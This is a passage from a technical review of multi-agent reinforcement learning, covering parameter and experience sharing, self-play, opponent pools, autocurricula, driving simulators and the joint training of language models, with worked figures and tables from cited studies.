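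The proof uses a task that works like a combination lock. At each step, one action keeps the agent on the right path, and any other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. With 12 steps and four actions per step, a lone agent that tries every action in turn needs up to 48 episodes. Four agents can try all four actions for the first step in one phase, all four for the second step in the next, and so on. With more agents, the group can test several steps at once.

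| Agents | Phases needed | Speed-up over 48 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 8 |
| 256 | 3 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 24 |
| 16.8 million | 1 | 48 |

The first four agents are worth their full number. After that, halving the number of phases means squaring the number of agents, because the group has to try every combination of the steps it tests together. Barnea and colleagues proved that any method with ρ phases, where ρ is smaller than H, needs at least on the order of

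A^((H − 1)/ρ) / ρ

agents per phase to guarantee a good result in every task.

With H phases, a polynomial number of agents is enough, about S⁶H⁶A/ε² per phase. The method learns one step of the task per phase. In phase 5, for example, it uses what it learned about the earlier steps to send agents to each state they are likely to reach at the fifth step, where they try the available actions. It skips states that hardly any policy can reach, since these have little effect on the result.

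The change between the two regimes is gradual. A group can halve the number of phases by treating each pair of steps as one step with A² actions, which may take about A times as many agents. The parallel method also has a much higher bound on the total number of episodes across all agents. The best methods for a single agent need about S²H³A/ε² episodes, and with ten states and ten steps, the parallel bound is 100 million times higher. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether parallel learning really needs more data or the gap comes from a weakness in their analysis.

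### One network trained by every agent

Agents in a shared world can pool their experience by sharing parameters. Each environment step then gives one network N agent samples, but the samples are not independent. In the earlier work-or-rest team, an agent's gradient estimate from one play has a variance of N − 1. If all the agents share a policy, the learner can average their N estimates. The average would have a variance of (N − 1)/N if the estimates were independent, but its actual variance is twice that because they all contain the same reward.

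| Agents | Plays needed with separate policies | Plays needed with a shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 40 | 8 |
| 101 | 400 | 8 |

The table shows how many plays it takes to bring the standard error down to 0.5. The shared policy needs hardly any more plays as the team grows, because the extra samples offset the noise from the extra agents. However, a team of 101 does not learn faster than a team of three. It would do so only if each agent's reward depended less on what the others do. Sharing a policy also deals with one source of drift, because every update changes all the agents in the same way.

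Papoudakis and colleagues benchmarked nine algorithms with and without parameter sharing, giving the shared networks each agent's identity as an extra input. Averaged over algorithms, sharing improved returns in every group of tasks except the simple matrix games, but the average differences do not look statistically significant. The gains were clearer in harder tasks, such as the simulated warehouse, where robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery.

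| Warehouse | Independent PPO, separate | Independent PPO, shared | Multi-agent PPO, separate | Multi-agent PPO, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 robots | 8.7 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| Small, 4 robots | 14.1 | 31.8 | 38.7 | 49.4 |
| Large, 4 robots | 5.8 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 27.0 |

Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that sharing helps most when rewards are rare, as they are on larger maps or with fewer agents. The warehouse results fit this explanation for map size, since both algorithms gained proportionally more on the large map, but the number of robots made little difference. Sharing also helped in hard StarCraft battles. On one map with ten agents, multi-agent PPO won 73 per cent of battles with a shared network and none with separate networks.

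Sharing a network did not always help. COMA, the method with a counterfactual baseline, collected 95 per cent of the food in one foraging task with separate networks and 61 per cent with a shared one. In simulated football, *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* found that separate networks did slightly better in some scenarios and worse in counterattacks, but took much longer to train.

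### When agents need to behave differently

A shared network works less well when agents have different jobs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a game where agents have to move to the landmark of their own colour but cannot see which colour they are. With 30 agents and five colours, separate networks scored −401. A fully shared network scored −1,438 because it could not distinguish the agents and sent them all to a compromise position. Adding each agent's identity as an input improved the shared network's score to −547, still worse than separate networks.

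A larger shared network did not solve the problem, even when its size grew in proportion to the number of colours. The researchers therefore suspect that the agents interfere with each other's learning, because an update that helps one colour can overwrite what the network had learned for another. Kim and Sung (2023), in *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point to how an agent's identity enters the network. The identity only adds a fixed offset to the first hidden layer, and every later calculation uses the same weights for all agents.

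In selective sharing, each group of similar agents shares one network. Before training, Christianos and colleagues let the agents act at random and train a model to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The model receives the agent's observation, its action, and a short code computed from its identity. Since the model already has the observation and action, the code can only capture how agents differ. A clustering algorithm then groups agents with similar codes.

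The total reward of all robots was measured in a warehouse where half the robots deliver shelves of one colour and half deliver another.

| Robots | Separate networks | One network per group | One network with identities | One network without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 1.0 |

Teams with one network per group earned 1.8, 2.6 and 2.0 per robot, so most of the rise in the total comes from having more robots. The separate networks learned almost nothing with 8 or 16 robots. The main benefit of selective sharing was therefore that it prevented learning from collapsing as the team grew.

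In the landmark game, the method worked with 200 agents, for which separate networks took too much computing to train. However, the groups stay fixed during training, and agents that start out identical but should take on different roles end up in the same group. Kim and Sung add that each group's network learns from fewer samples than a network shared by everyone. In their method, all agents use one network, each with a different random set of neurons switched off. Designers can control how much the agents share by changing how many neurons they switch off.

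### Does sharing remove the slowdown from non-stationarity?

Terry, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that more centralised training reduces the slowdown that changing partners cause, and that parameter sharing is the most centralised form. Their argument uses a model called MAILP, short for multi-agent informational learning process. Each agent has an amount of information between 0 and 1, made up of what it knows about the environment and about each other agent. At every step, it learns more about each partner, but part of what it knew goes out of date:

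gain = K × (information needed − information held)

loss = information held × (partner's total gain) ÷ (partner's total information after the gain)

The loss term represents drift. If a partner's information rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a sixth of what the agent knew about that partner becomes wrong. K measures how centralised the training is, and Terry and colleagues set it to 1 for parameter sharing because agents that use the same network always have up-to-date information about each other. The gain formula above assumes the fastest learning the model allows.

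There is a proven minimum learning time for agents that depend mostly on one another. In one example, three agents each need 90 per cent of their information to be about the other two, and the minimum is about 2 steps at K = 1, 67 at K = 0.1 and 700 at K = 0.01. A lone agent that learned at rates of 0.1 and 0.01 would still need at least 66 and 686 steps, so the minimum comes mostly from the low value of K and hardly at all from drift. The result is therefore not strong support for centralisation.

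The slowdown does appear when one steps through the model. At K = 0.1, a lone agent needs 66 steps, while the same three agents need more than 500. At K = 1, the three agents need 28. Changing partners therefore slow learning a great deal in the model, and a higher K makes up for much of this. However, K = 1 for parameter sharing is an assumption, and the model leaves out cross-agent noise, the extra samples that a shared network receives, and interference between agents with different jobs.

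Terry and colleagues also trained agents with 11 algorithms on three cooperative tasks, and independent learners always did worse than agents with a shared network. The paper's largest improvement, a 38-fold increase in reward, comes from replacing older algorithms with newer ones while keeping the shared network, so it does not measure the effect of sharing. The comparison with independent learners does measure that effect, but it does not show whether sharing helped by reducing drift or by supplying more data, because the shared networks trained on three to eight times as many samples, depending on the number of agents in the task.

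### Separate networks that share experience

Agents can also pool their experience while keeping their own networks. In 2020, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method of this kind called SEAC. Each agent trains on its own experience and on everyone else's. Agent i changes its policy πᵢ to reduce the loss

− log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × advantageᵢ − λ Σ wₖ × log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) × advantageₖ,

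where the sum runs over all the other agents k, and

wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) ÷ πₖ(aₖ | oₖ).

The first term is the ordinary loss for an independent learner. The advantage is r + γV(o′) − V(o), the amount by which the reward and the next observation turned out better than agent i's critic predicted. If it is positive, reducing the loss makes the action more likely. The second term does the same with other agents' actions, as if agent i had taken them. λ controls how much the other agents' experience counts. The researchers used λ = 1 and found that other values made little difference.

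The importance weight wₖ works like the one for replayed experiences, but here it corrects for another agent's policy having chosen the action. It does not correct for agent k reaching different situations or having different partners, since agent k learned alongside agent i, while agent i learns alongside agent k. These errors are small if the policies are similar. In training, most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5.

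The method requires all agents to have the same kinds of observations and actions, but their rewards may differ. Christianos and colleagues compared it with independent learners and with a single shared policy, using the same basic algorithm for all three.

| Task | Independent | One shared policy | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey, 3 agents | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, 3 agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
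| Small warehouse, 4 agents | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Large warehouse, 4 agents | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

In the warehouse tasks, groups of N agents that shared experience began to improve after roughly 1/N as many environment steps as independent learners, which is about the largest speed-up that extra data alone could give. The total number of agent samples the group needed stayed about the same. Sharing experience added less than 3 per cent to the running time. On the easiest foraging task, where rewards were easy to find, all three methods compared did about equally well.

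Agents with one shared policy had access to the same data and learned about as quickly at first, but their returns levelled off sooner. In the warehouses, their final returns were lower than those of the independent learners, whereas sharing a policy helped in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the benchmark's networks received each agent's identity, which allowed the robots to behave differently. The benchmark also gave all the robots a common reward.

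The researchers suggest that shared experience also helps by keeping the agents at a similar level. When independent learners share a warehouse, one robot may learn to deliver shelves before the others do and then take all the requests, leaving them little chance to practise. In the prey task, a predator that has learned to chase still fails if its partners have not. SEAC may therefore help both by giving the agents more data and by reducing harmful interaction between them, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

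### Where extra experience stops helping

Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the effect of having more agents share experience. Their agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a run ended when every agent had scored almost the maximum in ten consecutive episodes. Each agent had its own cart and pole, and the agents influenced each other only by exchanging experiences after each episode.

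Two agents that exchanged random experiences needed 318 episodes each on average, the same as one agent alone. In a method called focused experience sharing, each agent instead requested experiences from situations it had rarely met, which cut the average for two agents to 154 episodes. The next table shows the median number of episodes an agent needed as the group grew.

| Agents | Median episodes per agent | Speed-up | Episodes by all agents together |
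|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 1 | 254 |
| 2 | 111 | 2.3 | 222 |
| 4 | 99 | 2.6 | 396 |
| 10 | 123 | 2.1 | 1,230 |

The second agent more than halved the learning time. The next two together saved 12 episodes, and a group of ten was slower than a group of two. Drift cannot explain this pattern, because the agents never interacted in the environment. The exploration schedule may partly explain it. Every agent lowered its exploration rate from 1 to 0 over its own first 4,000 steps, however much data it received. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and early ones usually end much sooner, so the schedule sets a minimum learning time regardless of the number of agents.

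Souza and colleagues suspect that the agents received too much experience from other policies. After every episode, an agent could receive up to 128 experiences from each partner, so with ten agents it could receive up to 1,152 while gathering at most 200 of its own. When agents sent each other the experiences that had surprised the sender most, they took 53 per cent longer to learn than a lone agent, and 26 of 100 results were failures. The researchers suggest that the steady supply of new, high-priority experiences kept agents from replaying older ones before the memory discarded them.

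Importance weights reduce the error from using another policy's data, but they also make the data less informative. Suppose a partner picks each of two actions half the time, while the learner would pick them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and 100 of the partner's samples are about as informative as 61 of the learner's own.

When the agents share a world, correlation between their samples further reduces the samples' value. If each pair of samples has a correlation of c, then N samples are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.1, samples from ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent samples and those from 100 agents to 9.2, and adding more agents can never raise the total above ten.

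Agents that learn from the same data also become more alike. Their experience is then easier to use, because the importance weights stay close to 1, but less new, because similar agents visit similar states. In SEAC, the agents' policies stayed somewhat different because each network started from different random weights and received its own incentive to explore. Woo and colleagues' coverage result also depends on differences between agents, since agents that all follow the same policy cannot fill the gaps in each other's experience.

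## When do extra agents speed up learning through their behaviour?

Extra agents can also help a learner that receives none of their data. When they eat nearby food, learn to win more often or open a door, they change the situations the learner faces and what it has to do to earn a reward. Many of the experiments below also train one network on every agent's experience, so it is often hard to tell how much of the gain came from the extra data.

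### Crowding

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulated world modelled on online role-playing games. Many agents live on one map, and each earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives. An agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and uses one of each per step. Once either runs out, it loses health, and an agent that finds neither dies after about 37 steps. Water on the map never runs out, but a forest tile yields five units of food and then stays bare until it regrows, with a 2.5 per cent chance at each step.

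A tile therefore takes 40 steps on average to regrow and supplies at most an eighth of a unit per step, so each agent needs at least eight forest tiles. A lone agent can live off a small patch, but 16 agents need at least 128 tiles and 128 agents need at least 1,024. An agent in a crowd thus lives longer if it learns to reach places where the others have not yet eaten.

On a single fixed map, the agents covered more ground as the researchers allowed more of them to live at once. Part of this needs no learning, since 128 agents moving at random also visit more tiles than 16 do. A tournament gives better evidence about learning. Suarez and colleagues trained groups of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, then put two groups at a time on the same map and compared how long their members survived. Agents from the larger group always survived longer, although each network had trained on the same number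 of lifetimes. However, there was one network for every 16 agents, so the group of 128 had eight kinds of competitor while the group of 16 had one. The tournament therefore can't show whether numbers or variety mattered more.

Separately trained populations also spread out. A single population took one deep path into the map, while eight populations took many shorter paths in different regions. Agents that share a network can't outcompete each other, so a population does better if it finds an area with enough food for all its members and few rivals.

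Crowding adds little to learning when the environment has nothing new to learn. When every world had its own random map, groups of all sizes explored well and crowding had a weaker effect on coverage. Suarez and colleagues therefore call competition "a curriculum magnifier", meaning that it strengthens what agents can already learn from the environment. In the earlier traffic simulation, extra cars on a 400-metre loop had nowhere else to go, and all the cars drove more slowly. The benefit of crowding doesn't depend on drift, because a learner would have the same reason to explore if the agents eating the food were frozen.

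### Opponents that improve

Drift matters more when agents compete. In self-play, an agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves as the agent does. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a natural curriculum, because an opponent of the same level always keeps the task at about the right difficulty.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why the level matters. Suppose that an agent's chance of winning depends on how much more skilled it is than its opponent, as in the Elo ratings that chess players use:

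P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

where d is the difference in skill. A small gain in skill then raises P by P(1 − P) times that gain. This factor is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only 0.0099 against one that the agent beats 99 per cent of the time, so the learning signal is 25 times weaker. An opponent that almost always wins gives an equally weak signal. A frozen opponent therefore stops being useful once the agent has overtaken it, while in self-play P stays near 0.5.

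Competition can also create tasks that did not exist at the start. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earn 1 per step if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. Agents can push objects and lock them in place, but they get no direct reward for doing so.

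| Episodes so far | New behaviour | What the other side now has to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | How to block the seekers' view |
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together as a shelter | How to get over a wall |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter | How to keep ramps out of reach |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area | How to get over the wall without moving a ramp |
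| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | How to leave no box loose |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building | Nothing further appeared |

A ramp is of little use to a seeker until the hiders build walls. Seekers trained only against first-stage hiders would have little reason to learn about ramps, so here the hiders' changing behaviour drives the seekers' progress. Baker and colleagues did not test this by training seekers only against first-stage hiders. They compared competition with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Agents with this reward moved boxes a lot when it counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it covered everything the agents could observe. Competition directed the agents' exploration towards useful objects without researchers having to specify those objects.

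All the agents shared one network, but agents with separate networks also went through all six stages, given more data. The race therefore doesn't depend on shared experience, though it does depend on the scale of training. The standard setup used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play and took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Agents trained with half that batch size needed only slightly more episodes, but those trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which may keep agents from learning a counter-strategy. Agents trained in less varied rooms also went through fewer stages.

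Skills learned through competition transfer only partly to other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. The agents learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three, but had no advantage in counting hidden boxes or building a shelter. Bansal and colleagues exposed simulated wrestlers, which had learned to push an opponent out of a ring, to wind. In the weakest of five winds, the wrestlers stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the wrestlers averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

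### Self-play on the road

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent example, a driving simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network controls them all. A full training run covers about a trillion agent samples, or 1.6 billion kilometres, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

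The cars learned difficult skills late in training. In a test where several lanes had to merge into one, after 100 million samples the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. Merging three flows of traffic at a road closure took a trillion samples. Heavy traffic can only keep flowing once cars drive well enough not to crash, so as the cars improve, they face harder situations to practise.

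A driving policy trained through self-play, without human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks and averaged over three million kilometres between incidents in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also reports proportional gains from more self-play experience in systems that learn to drive from camera images. Neither result shows how much the other cars' behaviour contributed, because more self-play also means more data.

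*DriveZero* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between training a single learning car among other traffic and self-play, in which the learned policy also controls up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The two versions did about equally well on average across six tests, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates. Ten learning cars may be too few to create hard situations, or the simulated traffic may already have been demanding enough.

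### When a changing opponent helps

Known failures of plain self-play include cycling, forgetting and the collapse of one side, according to *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase each other.

A changing opponent helps only if the learner can still win sometimes. When Bansal and colleagues trained two simulated four-legged robots to race past each other, always against the latest version of the opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. This fits the Elo formula, in which a player that nearly always loses gets almost no signal. Competition may also fail to start because the agents lack basic skills. Simulated humans that cannot yet walk almost never win by chance, so the researchers added rewards for basic movement and phased them out over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training.

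New abilities also have to add to old ones. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a single rating and the difference between two ratings decides the result. In such a game, an agent that beats the latest opponent also beats all the weaker ones before it. Many games, including Colonel Blotto, are not transitive. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins between three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 4–4–2 loses to 5–0–5, which loses to 6–3–1, which loses to 4–4–2. An agent that always trains against its latest version can cycle through these splits forever, like the learners in matching pennies. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports this pattern in a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, where saved versions of a plain self-play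 agent alternated between beating and losing to each other.

The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in the training pool. An agent that meets all three Blotto splits equally often gains nothing by cycling through them, and does better with 6–1–3, which beats 4–4–2 and 5–0–5 and draws with 6–3–1. That split loses to 7–3–0, so the pool has to keep growing. OpenAI Five, the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past ones. Each past version had a score that fell when the current agent beat it, and the training system picked low-scoring versions less often. The agent therefore rarely met very old versions while it was improving quickly, and faced a wider range when progress slowed.

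Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of the opponent pool's age range. They trained wrestlers against opponents from different parts of the training history, then had the trained wrestlers play each other. The table gives the average share of games won, and draws are possible.

| Opponents come from | Two-legged wrestlers | Four-legged wrestlers |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25 per cent | 34 per cent |
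| The newest fifth of the history | 40 per cent | 36 per cent |
| The newest half | 63 per cent | 36 per cent |
| The whole history | 35 per cent | 50 per cent |

Training against the latest version of the opponent worked worst for both bodies. The researchers suggest that very old opponents helped only the four-legged wrestlers because an untrained two-legged wrestler falls over within a few steps, while an untrained four-legged one is still hard to push out of a small ring.

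A pool of past versions also slows drift. If an agent draws its opponents evenly from 1,000 past versions, adding one more changes about one game in 1,000, whereas an agent that always plays the latest version faces a new opponent after every update. The opponents in the pool still improve, but slowly enough for the agent to collect data about them.

Population training goes further by choosing opponents deliberately. One method that Balduzzi and colleagues describe plays all the agents in a population against each other, computes the population's equilibrium mixture, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. In a transitive game the mixture contains only the best agent, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. Balduzzi and colleagues' own version trains each agent in the mixture against the members it already beats or draws with. This keeps the population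 diverse, whereas training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors.

With equal amounts of training, their version outperformed the other methods in Blotto and a related game, and plain self-play came last. However, when the researchers kept all the versions that self-play had produced in Blotto and judged them as a population, self-play slightly outperformed the two simpler population methods. Part of the benefit therefore comes from keeping old agents.

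In the simulated games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), training needs a larger population as cycles become more common. *NeuPL* (2022) notes that self-play is enough in a purely transitive game, but that ruling out cycles in a realistic game requires an exhaustive search. Its method can represent cycles but behaves much like self-play if none appear.

### Skills that only work with familiar partners

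When agents have to coordinate, drift can lead them to a convention that outsiders don't share. In the earlier matching game, one pair of agents may settle on A and another on B. Each pair earns the full reward, but an agent from the first pair earns nothing with a partner from the second. A pool of past versions doesn't solve this if they all came from the same run.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents that earned 1 for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road. After 20 billion samples of self-play, the agents collided in 1.0 per cent of tests with copies of themselves. Among recordings of human drivers, they collided in 2.7 per cent of tests and were at fault in 2.1 per cent. The researchers then added a penalty for straying from a policy that imitates humans.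 With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault rate fell to 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a system that imitated 52 days of data and had no self-play. The recorded drivers can't react, so the tests with recordings measure whether the agents fit in with human habits, but not how people would respond to them.

Gigaflow prepares its agents for unfamiliar partners by giving each one its own randomly chosen weights on goals such as safety and obeying traffic lights. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each agent knows only its own weights, so it has to learn to cope with all these kinds of driver.

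Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in the style of Gigaflow on the equivalent of 57 to 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. On one test their policies scored about 30 out of 100, and Gigaflow's scored 93. Sometimes their car pulled out to overtake while another came towards it, and both braked and neither gave way. The learned policy may have relied on the other car to resolve such situations, as a copy of itself might. But much of the gap has other causes. For example, most of the red-light violations they inspected arose because the training simulator and the test define a violation differently.

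Agents can also get unfamiliar partners from independent training runs. Bansal and colleagues found that wrestlers overfitted to their particular opponent, so they trained three policies together and drew each one's opponents from all three. The best two-legged wrestler from this group beat the best from three separate self-play runs. The four-legged wrestlers gained nothing, possibly because their separate runs already produced similar behaviour.

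### Models to follow

Other agents can also show a learner what is possible, but an ordinary learner may get nothing from watching them, as *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) explains. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only the goal gives a reward. There are plenty of keys and the door closes behind each agent, so an expert can't make the task easier, but it does let the novice see an open door. If the novice earns no reward in that episode, its policy gradient is zero, so what it saw doesn't change its policy. Q-learning has a similar problem, because the estimated values also become zero when all rewards are zero.

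Ndousse and colleagues also trained the network to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. The prediction error is large when an expert does something unfamiliar, so the network has to learn about the expert even without a reward, but nothing forces the novice to copy the expert's behaviour.

One test of this used a game called Goal Cycle, where agents have to visit three identical-looking goals in a hidden order. The first goal an agent visits earns 1, as does each later goal visited in the right order, but a wrong one loses 1.5. After the first goal, an agent that moves between goals at random loses 0.25 per visit on average, so it learns to stop there. The experts had learned with a penalty that rose gradually. Agents also change colour as they earn rewards, so novices can see who is doing well.

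Novices that trained alone never earned a reward of more than 1, even with the prediction task, and neither did ordinary learners that trained beside experts. Novices with both the experts and the prediction task usually outperformed the experts, although some runs failed completely. When the experts made mistakes, only one run in five surpassed them. In environments without a penalty for wrong goals, the agents did not learn to follow anyone.

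The successful novices did better than the experts by waiting while an expert searched for the right order and took the penalties, then following that expert. This worked only while there was an expert to follow. In one run, the novice at first also did well when tested alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it came to depend on the expert and stopped exploring by itself. The researchers then switched to training in which 75 per cent of episodes had no expert. The agent kept its ability to follow others and, when alone, did better than agents that had always trained alone. This remedy rests on a single run, so it is less certain than the main result.

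This way of learning from others needs experts that already know the task, but a novice could learn from them even if their policies never changed.

### Help by accident

A teammate can also help without knowing how to do the task. Suppose a reward is behind a door that opens once the agents have pressed two switches. In each episode, an untrained agent presses each switch with probability 0.1 and, if the door is open, walks through with probability 0.1. A lone agent reaches the reward with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 episodes on average.

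With N agents in the same room, the chance that at least one of them takes a given step is 1 − 0.9^N, and the chance that someone reaches the reward is the cube of this number. The last column of the table gives the chance if the same agents practise in separate rooms.

| Agents | Someone reaches the reward, same room | Someone reaches the reward, separate rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
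| 2 | 0.7 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 4 | 4.1 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 10 | 27.6 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

Extra samples alone account for the gain in the last column. The rest of the gain comes from agents completing each other's steps, often by accident. The same exploration that makes rewards noisy in the climbing game makes these accidents possible here.

In this example, drift helps if the partner gets better at a step the learner still lacks. With one untrained partner, an untrained agent walks through the door itself about once in 277 episodes. If the partner learns to press the first switch 90 per cent of the time, this rises to once in 58. Teammates can also divide work that one agent could not finish in time. In hide-and-seek, teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, before the seekers could move than a single hider did.

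Free-riding is a risk here too. If the partner learns to press both switches every time, the other agent can earn the reward by learning only to walk through the door. Without the partner, it would press both switches in only 1 per cent of episodes. Training it alone part of the time would give it an incentive to learn the other steps, but this can help only once it sometimes presses both switches itself.

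Accidental help can also turn into interference. If each press flips a switch and one agent has learned to press it once, the switch ends up on only if the others press it an even number of times. With one partner that still presses at random with probability 0.1, this happens in 90 per cent of episodes, but with ten such partners it happens in only 55 per cent. The agents then have to explore less as they learn, or their accidental presses will keep turning the switch off and closing the door.

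## What happens when language models are trained together?

A language model can learn by trial and error much as the agents in earlier sections do. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the update makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. Much of the work below uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic because it compares each answer with the others in its group:

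advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

If six of eight answers are correct and earn 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

Language models trained at the same time may be modules of one pipeline, such as one that searches for documents and one that writes the answer. They may also be partners, such as a solver and a verifier, or a single model may play both sides of a game. The roles can share one network or have separate ones. To save memory, researchers often freeze a common base model and train only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role.

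Most systems with several language models only run agents that have already been trained. Their policies stay fixed, so there is no drift, but performance can still suffer as the group grows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 raised total completed tasks for most models but lowered nearly every model's efficiency.

 

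Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8. The agents had more partners to deal with in the same 20 rounds, and many requests went unanswered for too long.

Running more models also uses more computing, which can make a team look better than it is. *PACE* (2026) compares 318 multi-agent configurations from five studies with a single model. In 53 of them, the team beat the single model when it gave one answer, but not when it could draw several. Any claim that joint training helps needs a similar control that gives one trained model a comparable number of attempts.

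### How much data a divided task needs

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) compare one model that writes a whole answer with K models that each write one part of it in turn. They ask how many samples each approach needs to guarantee, with high probability, a result within ε of the best possible. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The effective number of trainable parameters is d in the single model and dᵢ in model i.

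| Arrangement | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| One model | d / ε² |
| K models, independent parts | (largest dᵢ) / ε² |
| K models, each part depends on earlier ones | K² × (d₁ + … + dₖ) / ε² |
| K models, parts treated as independent when they are not | (largest dᵢ) / (ε − 2α)² |

In the last row, α is the largest gap between the true reward and the average of the separate rewards for each part.

Suppose a system has three stages: one extracts figures from a document, one does calculations, and one writes a summary. A single model would need 300 parameters, while three specialists, one for each stage, would need 100 each. The tolerated error is 0.1.

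| Arrangement | Calculation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 300 / 0.1² | 30,000 |
| Independent stages | 100 / 0.1² | 10,000 |
| Dependent stages | 9 × 300 / 0.1² | 270,000 |
| Separate rewards, α = 0.02 | 100 / 0.06² | 27,800 |
| Separate rewards, α = 0.03 | 100 / 0.04² | 62,500 |

The calculations depend on the extracted figures, and the summary depends on both. Errors add up along this chain, so the bound for this case allows each stage only a third of the total error, and reaching a third of the error takes nine times as much data. If the stages were independent, every sample would train all three specialists at once, and each would have only 100 parameters to fit.

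The designers could instead reward each stage separately, for example by checking the arithmetic but not whether the figures were right. This saves data only while the separate rewards stay close to the true one. At α = 0.02 the specialists still need slightly less data than the single model, and at 0.03 they need about twice as much. At 0.05 and above, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the specialists may be learning the wrong task.

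The factor of nine probably overstates how much dependence increases the number of samples needed. The three specialists together form one policy with 300 parameters, and Su and Wu's bound for a single learner also applies to this policy. It gives 30,000 samples, the same as for one model, so dependence removes the advantage of splitting the task. The analysis assumes samples from a fixed distribution, so it does not account for drift.

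In Su and Wu's experiments, specialists needed less data than a single model when the parts of a task were independent, and more when each part depended on earlier ones. Both differences grew with the number of agents. The experiments used small networks on an artificial task and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics. For the independent version, Su and Wu joined several unrelated questions into one task. Few real tasks have this structure.

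### Three modules that learn from one answer

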